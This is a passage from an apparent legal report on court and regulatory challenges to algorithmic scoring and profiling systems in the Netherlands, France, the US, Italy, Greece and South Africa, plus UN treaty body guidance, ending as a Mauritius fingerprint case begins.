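Unequal selection is lawful if the authority can justify it, and DUO could not. Random checks from 2014 and 2017 showed that age and level of education did not predict misuse well enough. Distance had some predictive value, but only within certain ranges and only for students in higher education. DUO had not based the selection on validated research or properly evaluated it afterwards.

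On 29 October 2024 the District Court of Overijssel held, in one student's appeal, that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because the selection had been indirectly discriminatory, and that DUO could not use the evidence in that case. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled DUO's decision without the student having to prove where they had lived.

The ruling rested on the prohibition of discrimination. The Council of Europe's *Table of domestic caselaw* (2025) lists the case under Article 14 of the Convention and the general ban in Protocol 12. It also reports that the court required DUO to stop using the profile. But the minister had done that 16 months earlier, so the ruling added only a financial consequence.

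Thirteen days later, the education minister announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the profile since 2012. About 80 cases were pending, and the minister expected judges to decide them the same way. People whose cases had closed could have asked DUO to reopen them, but only 23 had. The government decided not to require the others to apply.

The plan would return money that DUO had taken or withheld from about 10,000 students. It would cost just over €47 million, or around €4,700 per student on average. Administration would cost another €14 million, which is why some accounts refer to €61 million in compensation. Some of the students had cheated, and the minister called paying them socially undesirable, but he saw no lawful way to keep their money once the evidence against them could no longer be used. DUO's *Jaarbericht 2024* says the work will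 continue over the coming years.

Home visits continue, and the ministry still planned to develop better checks. The student won without a law on algorithms. The newer EU AI Act might have been less useful. Holstege and colleagues include it among the laws that prohibit this kind of profiling, but Xenidis (2025), in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a report for the Council of Europe, warns that simple rule-based systems may fall outside the Act's definition of AI. A profile that adds up points for three facts is a likely example, whereas equality law applies whether or not a system meets that definition.

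### Nationality in the childcare benefits model

In the childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the Dutch government in 2021, the tax authority's risk model used nationality itself, rather than a proxy, as an indicator of fraud. The Dutch data protection authority found that collecting this information was neither necessary nor proportionate, and that using it in the model was discriminatory because it had no objective justification.

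The problem was obvious to an investigator who could see the list of indicators, whereas in the student case it took population statistics to reveal the problem. But parents could not see the list. Xenidis cites the scandal as an example of how hard it was for people to find out why a system had classed them as fraudsters, let alone challenge the result.

The finding also shows how data protection law can enforce equality. The authority treated discriminatory processing of personal data as unlawful processing, and it later applied the same reasoning to DUO's profile, as Computable reports. A data protection authority can investigate a model without waiting for a victim to prove anything, which partly makes up for claimants' inability to see how the model works. In both cases, however, the unlawful checks had gone on for years before the authority reached its conclusion.

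### Job advertisements on Facebook

Discrimination by a private company can be even harder to notice. An employer who advertises a job on Facebook chooses a broad audience, and software run by Facebook's owner, Meta, then selects who in that audience sees the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. If women have responded more often to advertisements for receptionists, the software may show the next one mainly to women, even when the employer wants to reach everyone. Men who never see the advertisement won't know they have anything to complain about.

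The campaign group Global Witness got around this by buying advertisements itself, since Meta tells advertisers how many men and women an advertisement has reached. In a British test in 2021, its advertisements linked to real vacancies, and it asked only that Facebook show them to adults in the country. Men made up 96 per cent of the people who saw the advertisement for mechanics, and women made up 95 per cent of those who saw the one for nursery nurses. Later tests in the Netherlands and France also produced audiences that matched gender stereotypes.

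In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that hears discrimination complaints, found that Meta had discriminated on the basis of sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. Meta has mainly responded to such criticism by saying that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. But the complaint was about how Meta's software distributed the advertisements after employers had made their targeting choices.

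The French Defender of Rights, an independent ombudsman, came to the same conclusion later in 2025. It classified the practice as indirect sex discrimination, recommended that Meta correct it and gave the company three months to report back. Meta said it disagreed.

Both bodies applied ordinary equality law to software its drafters had not foreseen, without needing a rule about algorithms. But neither can force Meta to change anything, because the Dutch institute's rulings are not binding and the French body issued recommendations. Someone would still have to bring a lawsuit, which their findings can support.

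Two Dutch MPs, Bamenga and Soepboer (2024), pointed out in *Motie van de leden Bamenga en Soepboer* that the country's general equal treatment act does not cover unilateral acts by the government, so people cannot take complaints about them to the Dutch institute that ruled against Meta. Students therefore could not complain to it about DUO.

### Getting enough evidence to start a case

The EU's equality directives shift the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination. According to Xenidis, this does too little for people facing automated systems. They may not know that an authority used one, and some national courts demand a lot of evidence before they shift the burden.

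The successful cases support her argument. In each, someone other than the victims produced the decisive information: journalists and the national statistics office in the student case, the data protection authority in the childcare case, and a campaign group with an advertising budget in the Meta case. Xenidis recommends stronger equality bodies, the public institutions that enforce discrimination law. Some can already go to court without an individual victim, but they still need a right to find out which systems are in use. Britain's public sector equality duty, which helped defeat the Welsh police in court, addresses the problem earlier by making authorities look for bias themselves.

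The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, so an organisation often lacks the information it needs to test its own system for bias. Unlike equality law, the AI Act permits the use of such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk.

Holstege and colleagues tested a method that does not need such data. Their software repeatedly divides students into groups to find those whom a profile flags unusually often. Applied to DUO's records, it picked out a group with more vocational students, people living near their parents, and people aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. Official statistics confirmed that the group resembled students with a non-European migration background. The test was easy because the software largely rediscovered the three criteria DUO had used. With a complex model,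 the method could reveal patterns that nobody had written down, but a human expert would still have to work out which protected group, if any, they affected.

The European Commission proposed another remedy, the AI liability directive, in 2022. It would have let courts order companies and authorities to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing harm. If they refused, the court would have presumed that they had broken their duties. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

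### When the score is accurate

DUO's profile was relatively easy to challenge because its criteria predicted so little. An accurate profile would be harder to challenge, because EU law allows a rule that discriminates indirectly if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Suppose the invented agency visits the 1,200 students on its list. If 4 per cent of all students misuse the grant, whatever their education or address, it will find about 48 cases. It would find just as many by visiting 1,200 students at random, so nothing justifies the fourfold gap. But if 8 per cent of the students on the list misuse the grant, it will find 96, and it can argue that the gap is a necessary result of effective checks. A judge would then have to decide whether finding 48 more cases justifies the gap, and whether a different criterion would find nearly as many with a smaller gap.

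The agency's figures may also mislead if they come from past checks that focused on one group, as the claimants in the SyRI case argued about poor neighbourhoods. Random checks avoid this distortion, so the results from 2014 and 2017 were strong evidence against DUO.

The EU directives allow only a short list of exceptions for direct discrimination, so accuracy is usually no defence. A great deal can therefore depend on whether discrimination is classed as direct or indirect. Xenidis expects judges to treat most proxies as indirect discrimination, unless a criterion such as place of residence is "inextricably" linked to ethnicity. She doubts that the open-ended justification available for indirect discrimination suits systems whose workings are so hard to examine. The European Convention on Human Rights allows justification for both kinds, so the classification matters less there.

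### People whom the directives do not protect

The EU directives cover six characteristics: sex, race or ethnic origin, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, and age. They do not cover poverty, although fraud models often single out poor people. Belgium discontinued a welfare fraud detection system called OASIS in 2023 after researchers exposed the risk that it discriminated against people in poverty. Under the directives, a claimant would have had to show that OASIS disadvantaged a group defined by one of the six characteristics.

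The EU Charter and the European Convention have longer, open-ended lists of protected grounds, including property and social origin. A judge can use them to protect people whom the directives leave out, but only in cases within each text's limited scope.

Discrimination based on a combination of characteristics poses a further difficulty. A model might give high scores to young mothers born abroad but not to women, young people or migrants in general. Xenidis notes that the directives, apart from a recent one on equal pay, still do not fully recognise such intersectional discrimination.

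### The challenge to France's family benefits score

A French case raises several of these issues. The family benefits agency, CNAF, gives each recipient a score that helps it choose whom to investigate. Its software analyses data on more than 32 million people every month, according to *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. In October 2024, the group and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to intervene. Ten more joined them in January 2026.

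The claimants rely on data protection law and the prohibition of discrimination. They say the score disadvantages women, disabled people and people living in poverty, among others. In one submission, La Quadrature du Net and the other organisations argue that targeting single-parent families is direct discrimination on grounds of sex. If judges accepted that, CNAF would find it much harder to defend the criterion by pointing to its accuracy. If the judges treated the targeting as indirect discrimination, CNAF could still try to show that single parents' files contain more errors and that checking them more often is necessary.

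Proof is less of an obstacle than usual because the claimants obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the study acknowledged the score's discriminatory effects. The claimants gave it to the court in December 2025. They also asked the Conseil d'État to refer questions to the Court of Justice of the EU. Xenidis considers this a chance for the EU court to address direct and indirect discrimination by algorithms. The claimants expected a public hearing in spring 2026.

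CNAF had previously refused to release the code of a model in use, but in January 2026 it began using a new model and published the source code. The claimants then requested the 2018 version, which CNAF was using when they sued. Cnaf (2026) describes the new model as a more transparent way of targeting checks, but the code shows only how the software awards points. To find out how often it selects single mothers, the claimants would also need data on the people it scores.

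The agency has also discussed random checks, which would be a more basic change. Notes from its ethics working group (Cnaf, 2025) describe a high risk of litigation over models like CNAF's across Europe and conclude that a debate about random checks will be hard to avoid. DUO adopted random checks in 2023. They give every recipient the same chance of a visit, but if CNAF's model does predict errors, inspectors would have to make more visits to find the same number.

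## Challenging a score in court: sentencing, teaching and welfare grants

The organisations suing France's family benefits agency have the source code of its new model and an internal study of its score. Most people who challenge a score have neither, and judges disagree about whether this makes the decision unfair. In July 2016, Wisconsin's highest court upheld a prison sentence even though the defendant could not see how software had calculated his risk of reoffending. The following year, a federal judge in Texas let teachers challenge a secret rating under the same constitutional guarantee of due process.

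### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the report prepared for his sentencing included risk scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe.

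COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to compare him with a group of similar people. It scores him from one to ten on the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new offence and of a violent offence. Loomis scored high on all three. The scores describe groups, so they can be badly wrong about an individual. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never been violent.

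The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them as a factor in the sentence anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, ruled out probation, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and made three due process arguments.

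Loomis argued first that he could not check whether the scores were accurate, because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly on the basis of a report that the defence could not see in full. The Wisconsin judges replied that Loomis and the sentencing judge had received the same COMPAS report. It listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including his 12 previous arrests, so he could correct any mistakes and argue that the scores were too high. They did not think he needed to know how the program turned the answers into scores. But even if all 21 answers are right, a defendant still can't find out whether the program gives too much weight to, say, an arrest at 16.

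He next argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but it expected sentencing judges to weigh the score against everything else they knew about the defendant.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The two sides could not agree on how it did so, because the method was secret. The judges held that including sex made the predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often on average, and that Loomis had not proved that the sentencing judge relied on his sex. He had not brought a separate equal protection claim. In equal protection cases, the US Supreme Court has rejected some distinctions between men and women even though statistics supported them.

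The appeal failed mainly because the sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given the scores "little or no weight". Yet at the original hearing he had named risk assessment tools as one of his reasons for ruling out probation. A judge's later account of his own reasoning is weak evidence, and a defendant has almost no way to disprove it.

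### The warnings judges must receive

The Wisconsin judges limited how courts may use the scores. A court may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. It may consider the score when deciding whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision, but the score may not be the deciding factor. The court must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

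Any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must carry these warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately label minority offenders as high-risk.
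- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study checking it against Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The five warnings give a judge reasons for caution but no way to tell whether a defendant's score of eight should have been a five. The research available in 2016 would not have settled the matter either. A New York study found the predictions satisfactory, but a 2010 California study found that the general score met the usual standard and the violence score did not.

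Two of the judges who agreed with the result had reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wrote that she and her colleagues had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused, over her objection, to accept a written submission from Northpointe. She would have required every sentencing judge to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect due process.

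### Houston's secret teacher ratings

From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) explains how it worked:

1. The program measured how much a teacher's students had improved in standardised tests and compared this with the average improvement across Texas.
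2. It divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty.
3. It sorted the result into five ratings. Anything below −2 was "well below" the expected growth.

Suppose a teacher's students fall three points short of the average. If the standard error is 1.4, her result is about −2.1 and she gets the lowest rating; if it is 1.6, her result is about −1.9 and she gets the second lowest. The teachers' expert testified that there was no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99.

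The ratings made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and the district added low scores to its list of reasons for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, but about 20 to 25 per cent of them left each year.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued. Under American law, a public employee with a contract has a property interest in the job, so due process applies. In that part of the country, a school district must give a teacher the reasons for her dismissal in enough detail for her to show any error.

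The judge found strong evidence that Houston had not done this. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, but still could not reproduce the scores. Correcting one teacher's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. The district gave this as a reason for not recalculating scores. The judge inferred that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

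The judge relied on a 1982 ruling about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples were no longer available, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeal court held that this denied them due process, and that being told how the laboratory generally tested samples was not enough. The judge considered the teachers' case stronger in one respect, because urine tests are routine, while experts still disputed whether EVAAS could measure good teaching.

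The district argued that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but said the district could not violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. The proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", which meant the district might have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers.

### What the teachers lost, and how the case ended

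The teachers' other claims, including one for equal protection, failed. They argued that the scores were too unreliable to have any rational connection with good teaching. The judge held that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The judge also rejected the claim that the system was too vague, because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score.

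Due process therefore protected the teachers against miscalculated scores but did not require the district to use a good measure. If SAS had published its code and every calculation had been correct, the district could probably have kept dismissing teachers under a formula that many experts distrusted.

The May 2017 ruling decided only that the due process claim could go to trial. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported that the two sides settled that October. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that they could not independently test. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and to set up a panel with teachers to advise on appraisals. The local union's president said this ended such dismissals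 in practice, because the district had no contractor that could meet the court's standard. The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

### Why secrecy defeated one system and not the other

The Texas judge mentioned the Wisconsin case, Loomis, in a footnote and described COMPAS as a "non-determinative" factor in sentencing. This is the main legal difference between the two rulings. Houston also argued that a hearing officer could treat the score as just one factor, but the judge did not believe that an officer would ignore the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher. He had the district's targets and dismissal letters as evidence, whereas the only evidence in Loomis was a transcript and the sentencing judge's assurance that the scores had made no difference.

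Another difference was that Loomis could check the arrests and failed periods of supervision behind his score, while a teacher could not check even the inputs to hers. Her score depended on the test results of students across the state.

The remedies sought may also have mattered. Loomis wanted a new hearing in his own case, and a score that had not changed his sentence was a poor reason to grant one. The teachers wanted an order against a policy, and a realistic threat to their jobs was enough for that.

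These differences make the two rulings compatible, but it is odd that a person facing prison received less access to the calculation than the Texas judge thought necessary for a person facing dismissal. The Wisconsin approach also lets an authority keep a score secret and defend its use by saying that it was only one factor among several. The person affected will struggle to show how much the score mattered.

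### The duty to give reasons in Italy and Greece

Administrative courts in Europe have instead asked whether the authority has explained its decision. The Council of Europe summarises one Italian and one Greek example.

Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign secondary school teachers to posts around the country according to their preferences and rankings. The results included many anomalies. In judgment 2270/2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, found that the algorithm breached the principles of impartiality, publicity and transparency because nobody could understand the criteria behind its assignments. The court took the illogical results as a sign that such procedures need human oversight.

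The Greek case concerned subsidies for young graduates in the professions. A civil engineer received an automated refusal based on information such as income, profession, age and years of activity. In judgment 1206/2024, Greece's Council of State held that such a decision must state the facts the algorithm used and the key stages of its calculation.

The authority might explain in its refusal that the engineer received 40 points for income and 10 for years of activity, and that applicants needed 55. He could then see whether it had used the wrong income or missed a year of work. This standard is similar to the explanation that companies owe their customers under EU data protection law, but here it applies to the decision itself, so an authority must be able to reconstruct the calculation for its refusal to be lawful.

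Under this approach, the person affected does not have to prove that the score was decisive or wrong. A similar Dutch ruling from 2017 required the government to disclose the data and workings of AERIUS, software it used for environmental permits. Loomis would have had a stronger argument under these rules, although they govern administrative authorities, not sentencing judges.

The duty has its own limits. An authority can meet it by giving a better explanation for the same result, and clear reasons do not make the criteria fair. Even a full explanation of a refusal may be useless to someone who has no way to submit the evidence that would disprove it, as happened to millions of people in South Africa.

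### How automated vetting excluded South African grant applicants

In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for unemployed adults during the pandemic. It first paid R350 a month and now pays R370, or about US$23. The facts come mainly from the High Court of South Africa's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025).

New regulations in April 2022 required people to apply online. The South African Social Security Agency could check each application against government databases, such as those for tax and unemployment insurance, and ask banks how much money the applicant had received that month. If the databases and the bank disagreed, the 2022 rules required the agency to use the bank's answer. Later regulations did not specify how to resolve such conflicts.

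The income limit is now R624 a month. Suppose a woman with no job receives R700 from her cousins towards a funeral. The bank check shows the deposit but not its purpose, so the agency can reject her application that month for exceeding the limit. The claimants also complained that the check could count money twice when one member of a household passed it to another. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that without human review the system misreads how people in informal work make a living.

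The databases also contained old information. The claimants cited a 2021 report by a labour research unit, which found that some of the unemployment data was one to two years out of date. The report estimated that the system rejected 4.5 million of the 13 million people who were eligible, or about 35 per cent.

Rejected applicants could appeal to a tribunal, again only online, but the regulations barred them from submitting any evidence that was not in their application. The woman in the example could not send a letter about the funeral. Government lawyers conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

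Between March and April 2022, the number of approved applicants fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026), attributes the fall to the new digital process. This probably explains only part of it, because the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350. The government raised the limit to R624 after another organisation, Black Sash, sued.

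### The rights at stake and the order

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants brought the case in 2023. They relied mainly on section 27 of the South African Constitution, which gives people who cannot support themselves a right of access to social assistance. The state must take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to realise the right over time. The case also concerned the rights to equality and dignity. Gaffley lists equality among the rights that the court found the online-only process affected.

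Secrecy mattered less to the welfare claimants than to Loomis or the Houston teachers because the claimants had a right to assistance. They did not need to see the formula to show that the system was turning away people who qualified.

The National Treasury answered that any reasonable benefit system needs safeguards against fraud and that bank data was the most reliable way to check incomes. It said ignoring loans and gifts could cost up to R60 billion a year. The government also argued that the grant could have stricter procedures than other grants because it was temporary relief.

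Judge Leonard Twala accepted that safeguards were necessary, but held that they had to be reasonable and fair and must not exclude people entitled to the money. He also held that the SRD grant was permanent and had the same legal status as other grants, for which people can apply in person. *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Twala found the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of keeping people out. *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (Institute for Economic Justice, 2026) quotes him as calling it "unconscionable" to budget for 10.5 million people when the government accepted that more than 18.3 million lacked sufficient means.

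On 23 January 2025 he declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid. The main changes were these:

- People must be able to apply in person as well as online.
- The rules authorising the automated bank and database checks are invalid, according to Gaffley. One-off payments and gifts no longer count as income, as Damons (2026), in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, reports.
- Rejected applicants may submit new evidence on appeal, and the government must deal with late and missing payments to people it has already approved, according to Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), a law firm's summary.
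- The government must raise the grant and the income limit progressively in line with the cost of living. The Institute for Economic Justice says it had four months to produce a plan for the grant's value.

### The appeal

Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025 because of the case's "complexity and seriousness" (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury's lawyer said the claimants' proposed changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, and that Twala had paid too little attention to the separation of powers. The claimants' lawyer replied that the Treasury was presenting the highest possible costs, although the claimants were seeking gradual increases.

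The judges' questions, as Damons reports them, were mostly about access. One asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at the agency's offices. The government pointed to self-service kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes.

According to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026), the court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. It could therefore still overturn Twala's order. About 8 million people receive the grant, which remains at R370. The government has extended the grant until March 2028, but says it cannot finalise the replacement policy until the judges decide. The government's strongest ground is the cost of a higher grant, but that does little to justify refusing to look at an applicant's evidence.

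### Whether a human reviewer helps

Courts often treat human involvement as the remedy for a bad automated result, but the record in these cases offers only limited support for this. The evidence comes from administrative practice, not controlled experiments, so it cannot show how often reviewers who see a wrong score will correct it. It does show several ways review can fail.

A reviewer may lack independent information to check a score against. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with risk scores in about 10 per cent of cases, but this prediction doesn't show how many errors they corrected. The judge who sentenced Loomis said COMPAS had reinforced his own view. He and the program had both used the same criminal history, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it appeared.

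An employer may also encourage reviewers to agree with the score. Houston's teachers alleged that the district made supervisors align their ratings of classroom teaching with the EVAAS scores. The district denied it, and the judge found enough evidence on both sides for a trial. If the allegation was true, the supervisors' ratings depended partly on the scores, which made them less useful for exposing a mistaken score.

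In South Africa, the appeal rules prevented reviewers from seeing the evidence they needed. According to allAfrica (2026), the claimants told the appeal judges that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33 per cent and that 99 per cent of appeals failed. If the first figure is roughly right, a working appeal system should have reversed far more than 1 per cent of the decisions appealed.

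Reviewers can also make a system's results worse. The Dutch staff who chose students for home visits widened the gap the software had created. German officials, by contrast, discarded more than half of the database matches on air passengers, probably because they could compare each booking with the police record.

The South African government's lawyer told the appeal court that replacing automated vetting with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", because the system includes about 15 million people. The concern is realistic if an official has to check everyone. At five minutes each, one round of checks would take 1.25 million hours, and the agency repeats its checks every month. The claimants instead asked for help for people who cannot apply online, better rules on what counts as income, and appeals that consider new evidence. An official would then need to examine only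 the disputed cases, using documents the software did not have.

A right to human review helps little unless people also have the right to know the reasons for a decision and to submit evidence. Someone also has to compare the corrected decisions with the facts to find out whether the reviews work.

### The four questions

| | Wisconsin | Houston | Italy and Greece | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
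| Which right did the work? | None, because the due process claim failed | Due process | The duty to give reasons and related principles of administrative law | The right to social assistance, with equality and dignity |
| What changed? | Judges must receive warnings and give independent reasons | The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not test | Authorities must be able to explain automated results | The High Court ordered in-person applications, fairer checks and proper appeals, but the case is under appeal |
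| What stayed as it was? | The secret formula and its use in sentencing | The secret formula, and the freedom to use poor measures | The freedom to use algorithms | The grant's value and income limit, while the appeal is pending |
| Did anyone need a technology-specific law? | No, though one could have required disclosure | No | No | Not to win, though the government would have to amend the grant's rules on automated checks |

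## What the United Nations treaty bodies have done

Courts and national authorities decided all the cases described so far. The UN's treaty bodies, the committees that monitor its human rights treaties, cover far more countries but cannot compel any of them to act. Even so, they have explained in some detail how governments should use profiling software and facial recognition. In 2021 one of them found that Mauritius would violate a man's right to privacy by storing his fingerprints on an identity card.

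### How a treaty body works

A treaty body has three tools:

- It writes general comments, which interpret a treaty for all the states that have joined it. Some committees call them general recommendations.
- It reviews each state every few years. The government submits a report and answers the members' questions, and the committee then publishes criticisms and recommendations.
- It decides complaints from individuals, if the state has accepted the procedure, and publishes its conclusions as "views".

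States must follow the treaties they ratify, but they are not legally bound by the committees' interpretations. Moeckli's *Introductory Note to General Recommendation No. 36 (2020)* describes the recommendations of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination as "authoritative guidance" for the 182 states that have ratified its treaty. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, said in 2010 that it gives "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretations. But in *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), it rejected the racial discrimination committee's view that the treaty's ban on discrimination by national origin also covers a person's current nationality. This disagreement could matter for a risk model like the one in the Dutch childcare scandal, which used nationality as an indicator.

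Before complaining to the Human Rights Committee, a person must try the available national remedies, unless these take unreasonably long. The rule gives national judges the first chance to correct a violation, and they can often do more than the Committee, such as annul a statute. It also limits which disputes reach the Committee. The groups that defeated SyRI had no need to complain there because they had already won in a national court. Someone who does not know that an authority has scored her cannot bring the national case that must come first. Europeans who lose in their national courts can also go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where they may obtain a binding judgment.

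### Algorithms and racial profiling

*General recommendation No. 36 (2020) on preventing and combating racial profiling* (2020), from the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, is the most detailed of the three main texts on automated systems, but it covers only law enforcement. The 1965 treaty it interprets does not mention racial profiling, so the Committee derived the prohibition from the treaty's articles on equality before the law and on the state's duty not to discriminate. The Committee defines profiling as police "relying, to any degree, on race, colour, descent or national or ethnic origin" to decide whom to investigate. Under that definition, a police model could not use ethnicity even as a minor factor that improved its accuracy.

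A model that uses postcodes does not obviously rely on race, but the Committee also wants states to prevent a disproportionate impact on protected groups. It warns that biased arrest records can create a feedback loop. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police patrol the first twice as heavily and make 200 arrests there and 100 in the second. Software trained on those records rates the first district as riskier, so police send more patrols there. Those patrols make more arrests, which seem to confirm the rating.

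The Committee recommends that governments:

- define the purpose and limits of a profiling system, by law or other measures, before they buy or use it
- tell the public that they use the system, how it works and what data it uses
- let researchers and civil society groups examine the code
- assess discriminatory effects before and throughout its use, and involve the groups it may affect
- consider a pilot under independent supervision before using facial recognition nationwide
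- avoid a technology if an assessment finds a high risk of discrimination.

Companies should accept independent audits, and should not sell a system if its risks are too high or impossible to reduce.

Some of these recommendations go further than the court rulings. The Dutch judges in the SyRI case did not require the government to publish its model, and the judges in the Welsh facial recognition case found the manufacturer's secrecy understandable. The Committee recommends giving outsiders access to the code, but does not explain what should happen if a company claims a trade secret or if offenders could use the code to avoid detection.

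Its wording also leaves governments some discretion. The members write that states "are obliged" to take steps against racial profiling, but use "should" in the recommendations on AI. A government could therefore accept the prohibition and argue that publishing code is only one way to comply.

### Children's data

The Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* covers a much wider range of technology. Völkerrechtsblog's *Leaving the Pre-Digital Era, Finally!* (2021) describes it as the first general comment by a UN treaty body to deal explicitly with the digital environment. The Committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries while preparing it.

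Its strictest recommendation is a legal ban on profiling or targeting children of any age for commercial purposes, whether companies know a child's characteristics or infer them. For example, a shop could not guess from a girl's late-night searches that she is lonely and use this to sell her something. The EU's rule on automated decisions would probably not help her, because an advertisement rarely has a legal or similarly significant effect.

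An interference with a child's privacy must meet the usual privacy tests, and it must also use as little data as possible and respect the child's best interests. Governments should require companies to assess how their services affect children's rights and to publish the results.

Other parts are too broad to apply literally. The Committee wants states to ensure that nobody uses automated systems to influence children's behaviour or emotions. That would stop a reading app from praising a child for finishing a book, which the members presumably did not intend. A legislator would have to decide where encouragement becomes manipulation.

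### Surveillance of protests

In General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly, the Human Rights Committee rejects the argument that people give up their privacy by protesting in public. It considers that facial recognition can violate the privacy of people in a crowd, as can monitoring social media to find out who took part. Both points apply to the case that the Moscow protester Nikolay Glukhin later won at the European Court of Human Rights.

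The Committee accepts that authorities may sometimes collect information to help a protest go smoothly, but they need a published legal framework, court review and independent oversight of decisions to collect, share or keep the data. Protesters may generally wear masks, including to protect themselves from new surveillance technologies, unless their conduct gives reasonable grounds for arrest or there is a similarly strong reason to identify them.

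The Committee takes its firmest position on weapons. It interprets a 1966 treaty to mean that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly if the weapons can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention.

All three committees rely on existing rights, but they also expect governments to pass ordinary statutes. The Committee on the Rights of the Child, for instance, cites the lack of laws that punish digital violations as one reason children struggle to obtain justice.

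### New comments in 2025 and 2026

More recently, the treaty bodies have mostly written about other subjects. In November 2025 the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adopted a general comment on the environment and sustainable development. Surasky (2025), in *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, criticises the comment for omitting AI entirely. The Committee will next write about armed conflict, according to NORRAG's *Call for Inputs* (2026).

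The Human Rights Committee is working on a general comment on freedom of association. It completed a first reading in March 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026) and accepted outside comments until 30 June (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *freedom of assembly and association*, 2026). The general comment could address software that maps who belongs to a trade union or political group.

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights published a report in June 2026 on what existing law requires of states throughout the life of an AI system. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises the report. The High Commissioner is a UN official, not a treaty body, and has no power to decide complaints.

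### Fingerprints on identity cards in Mauritius

The complaint closest to these issues concerned stored fingerprints. In 2013 Mauritius passed a law for a new identity card with a chip containing the holder's fingerprints. Maharajah Madhewoo never applied for the card and challenged the law in the national courts.

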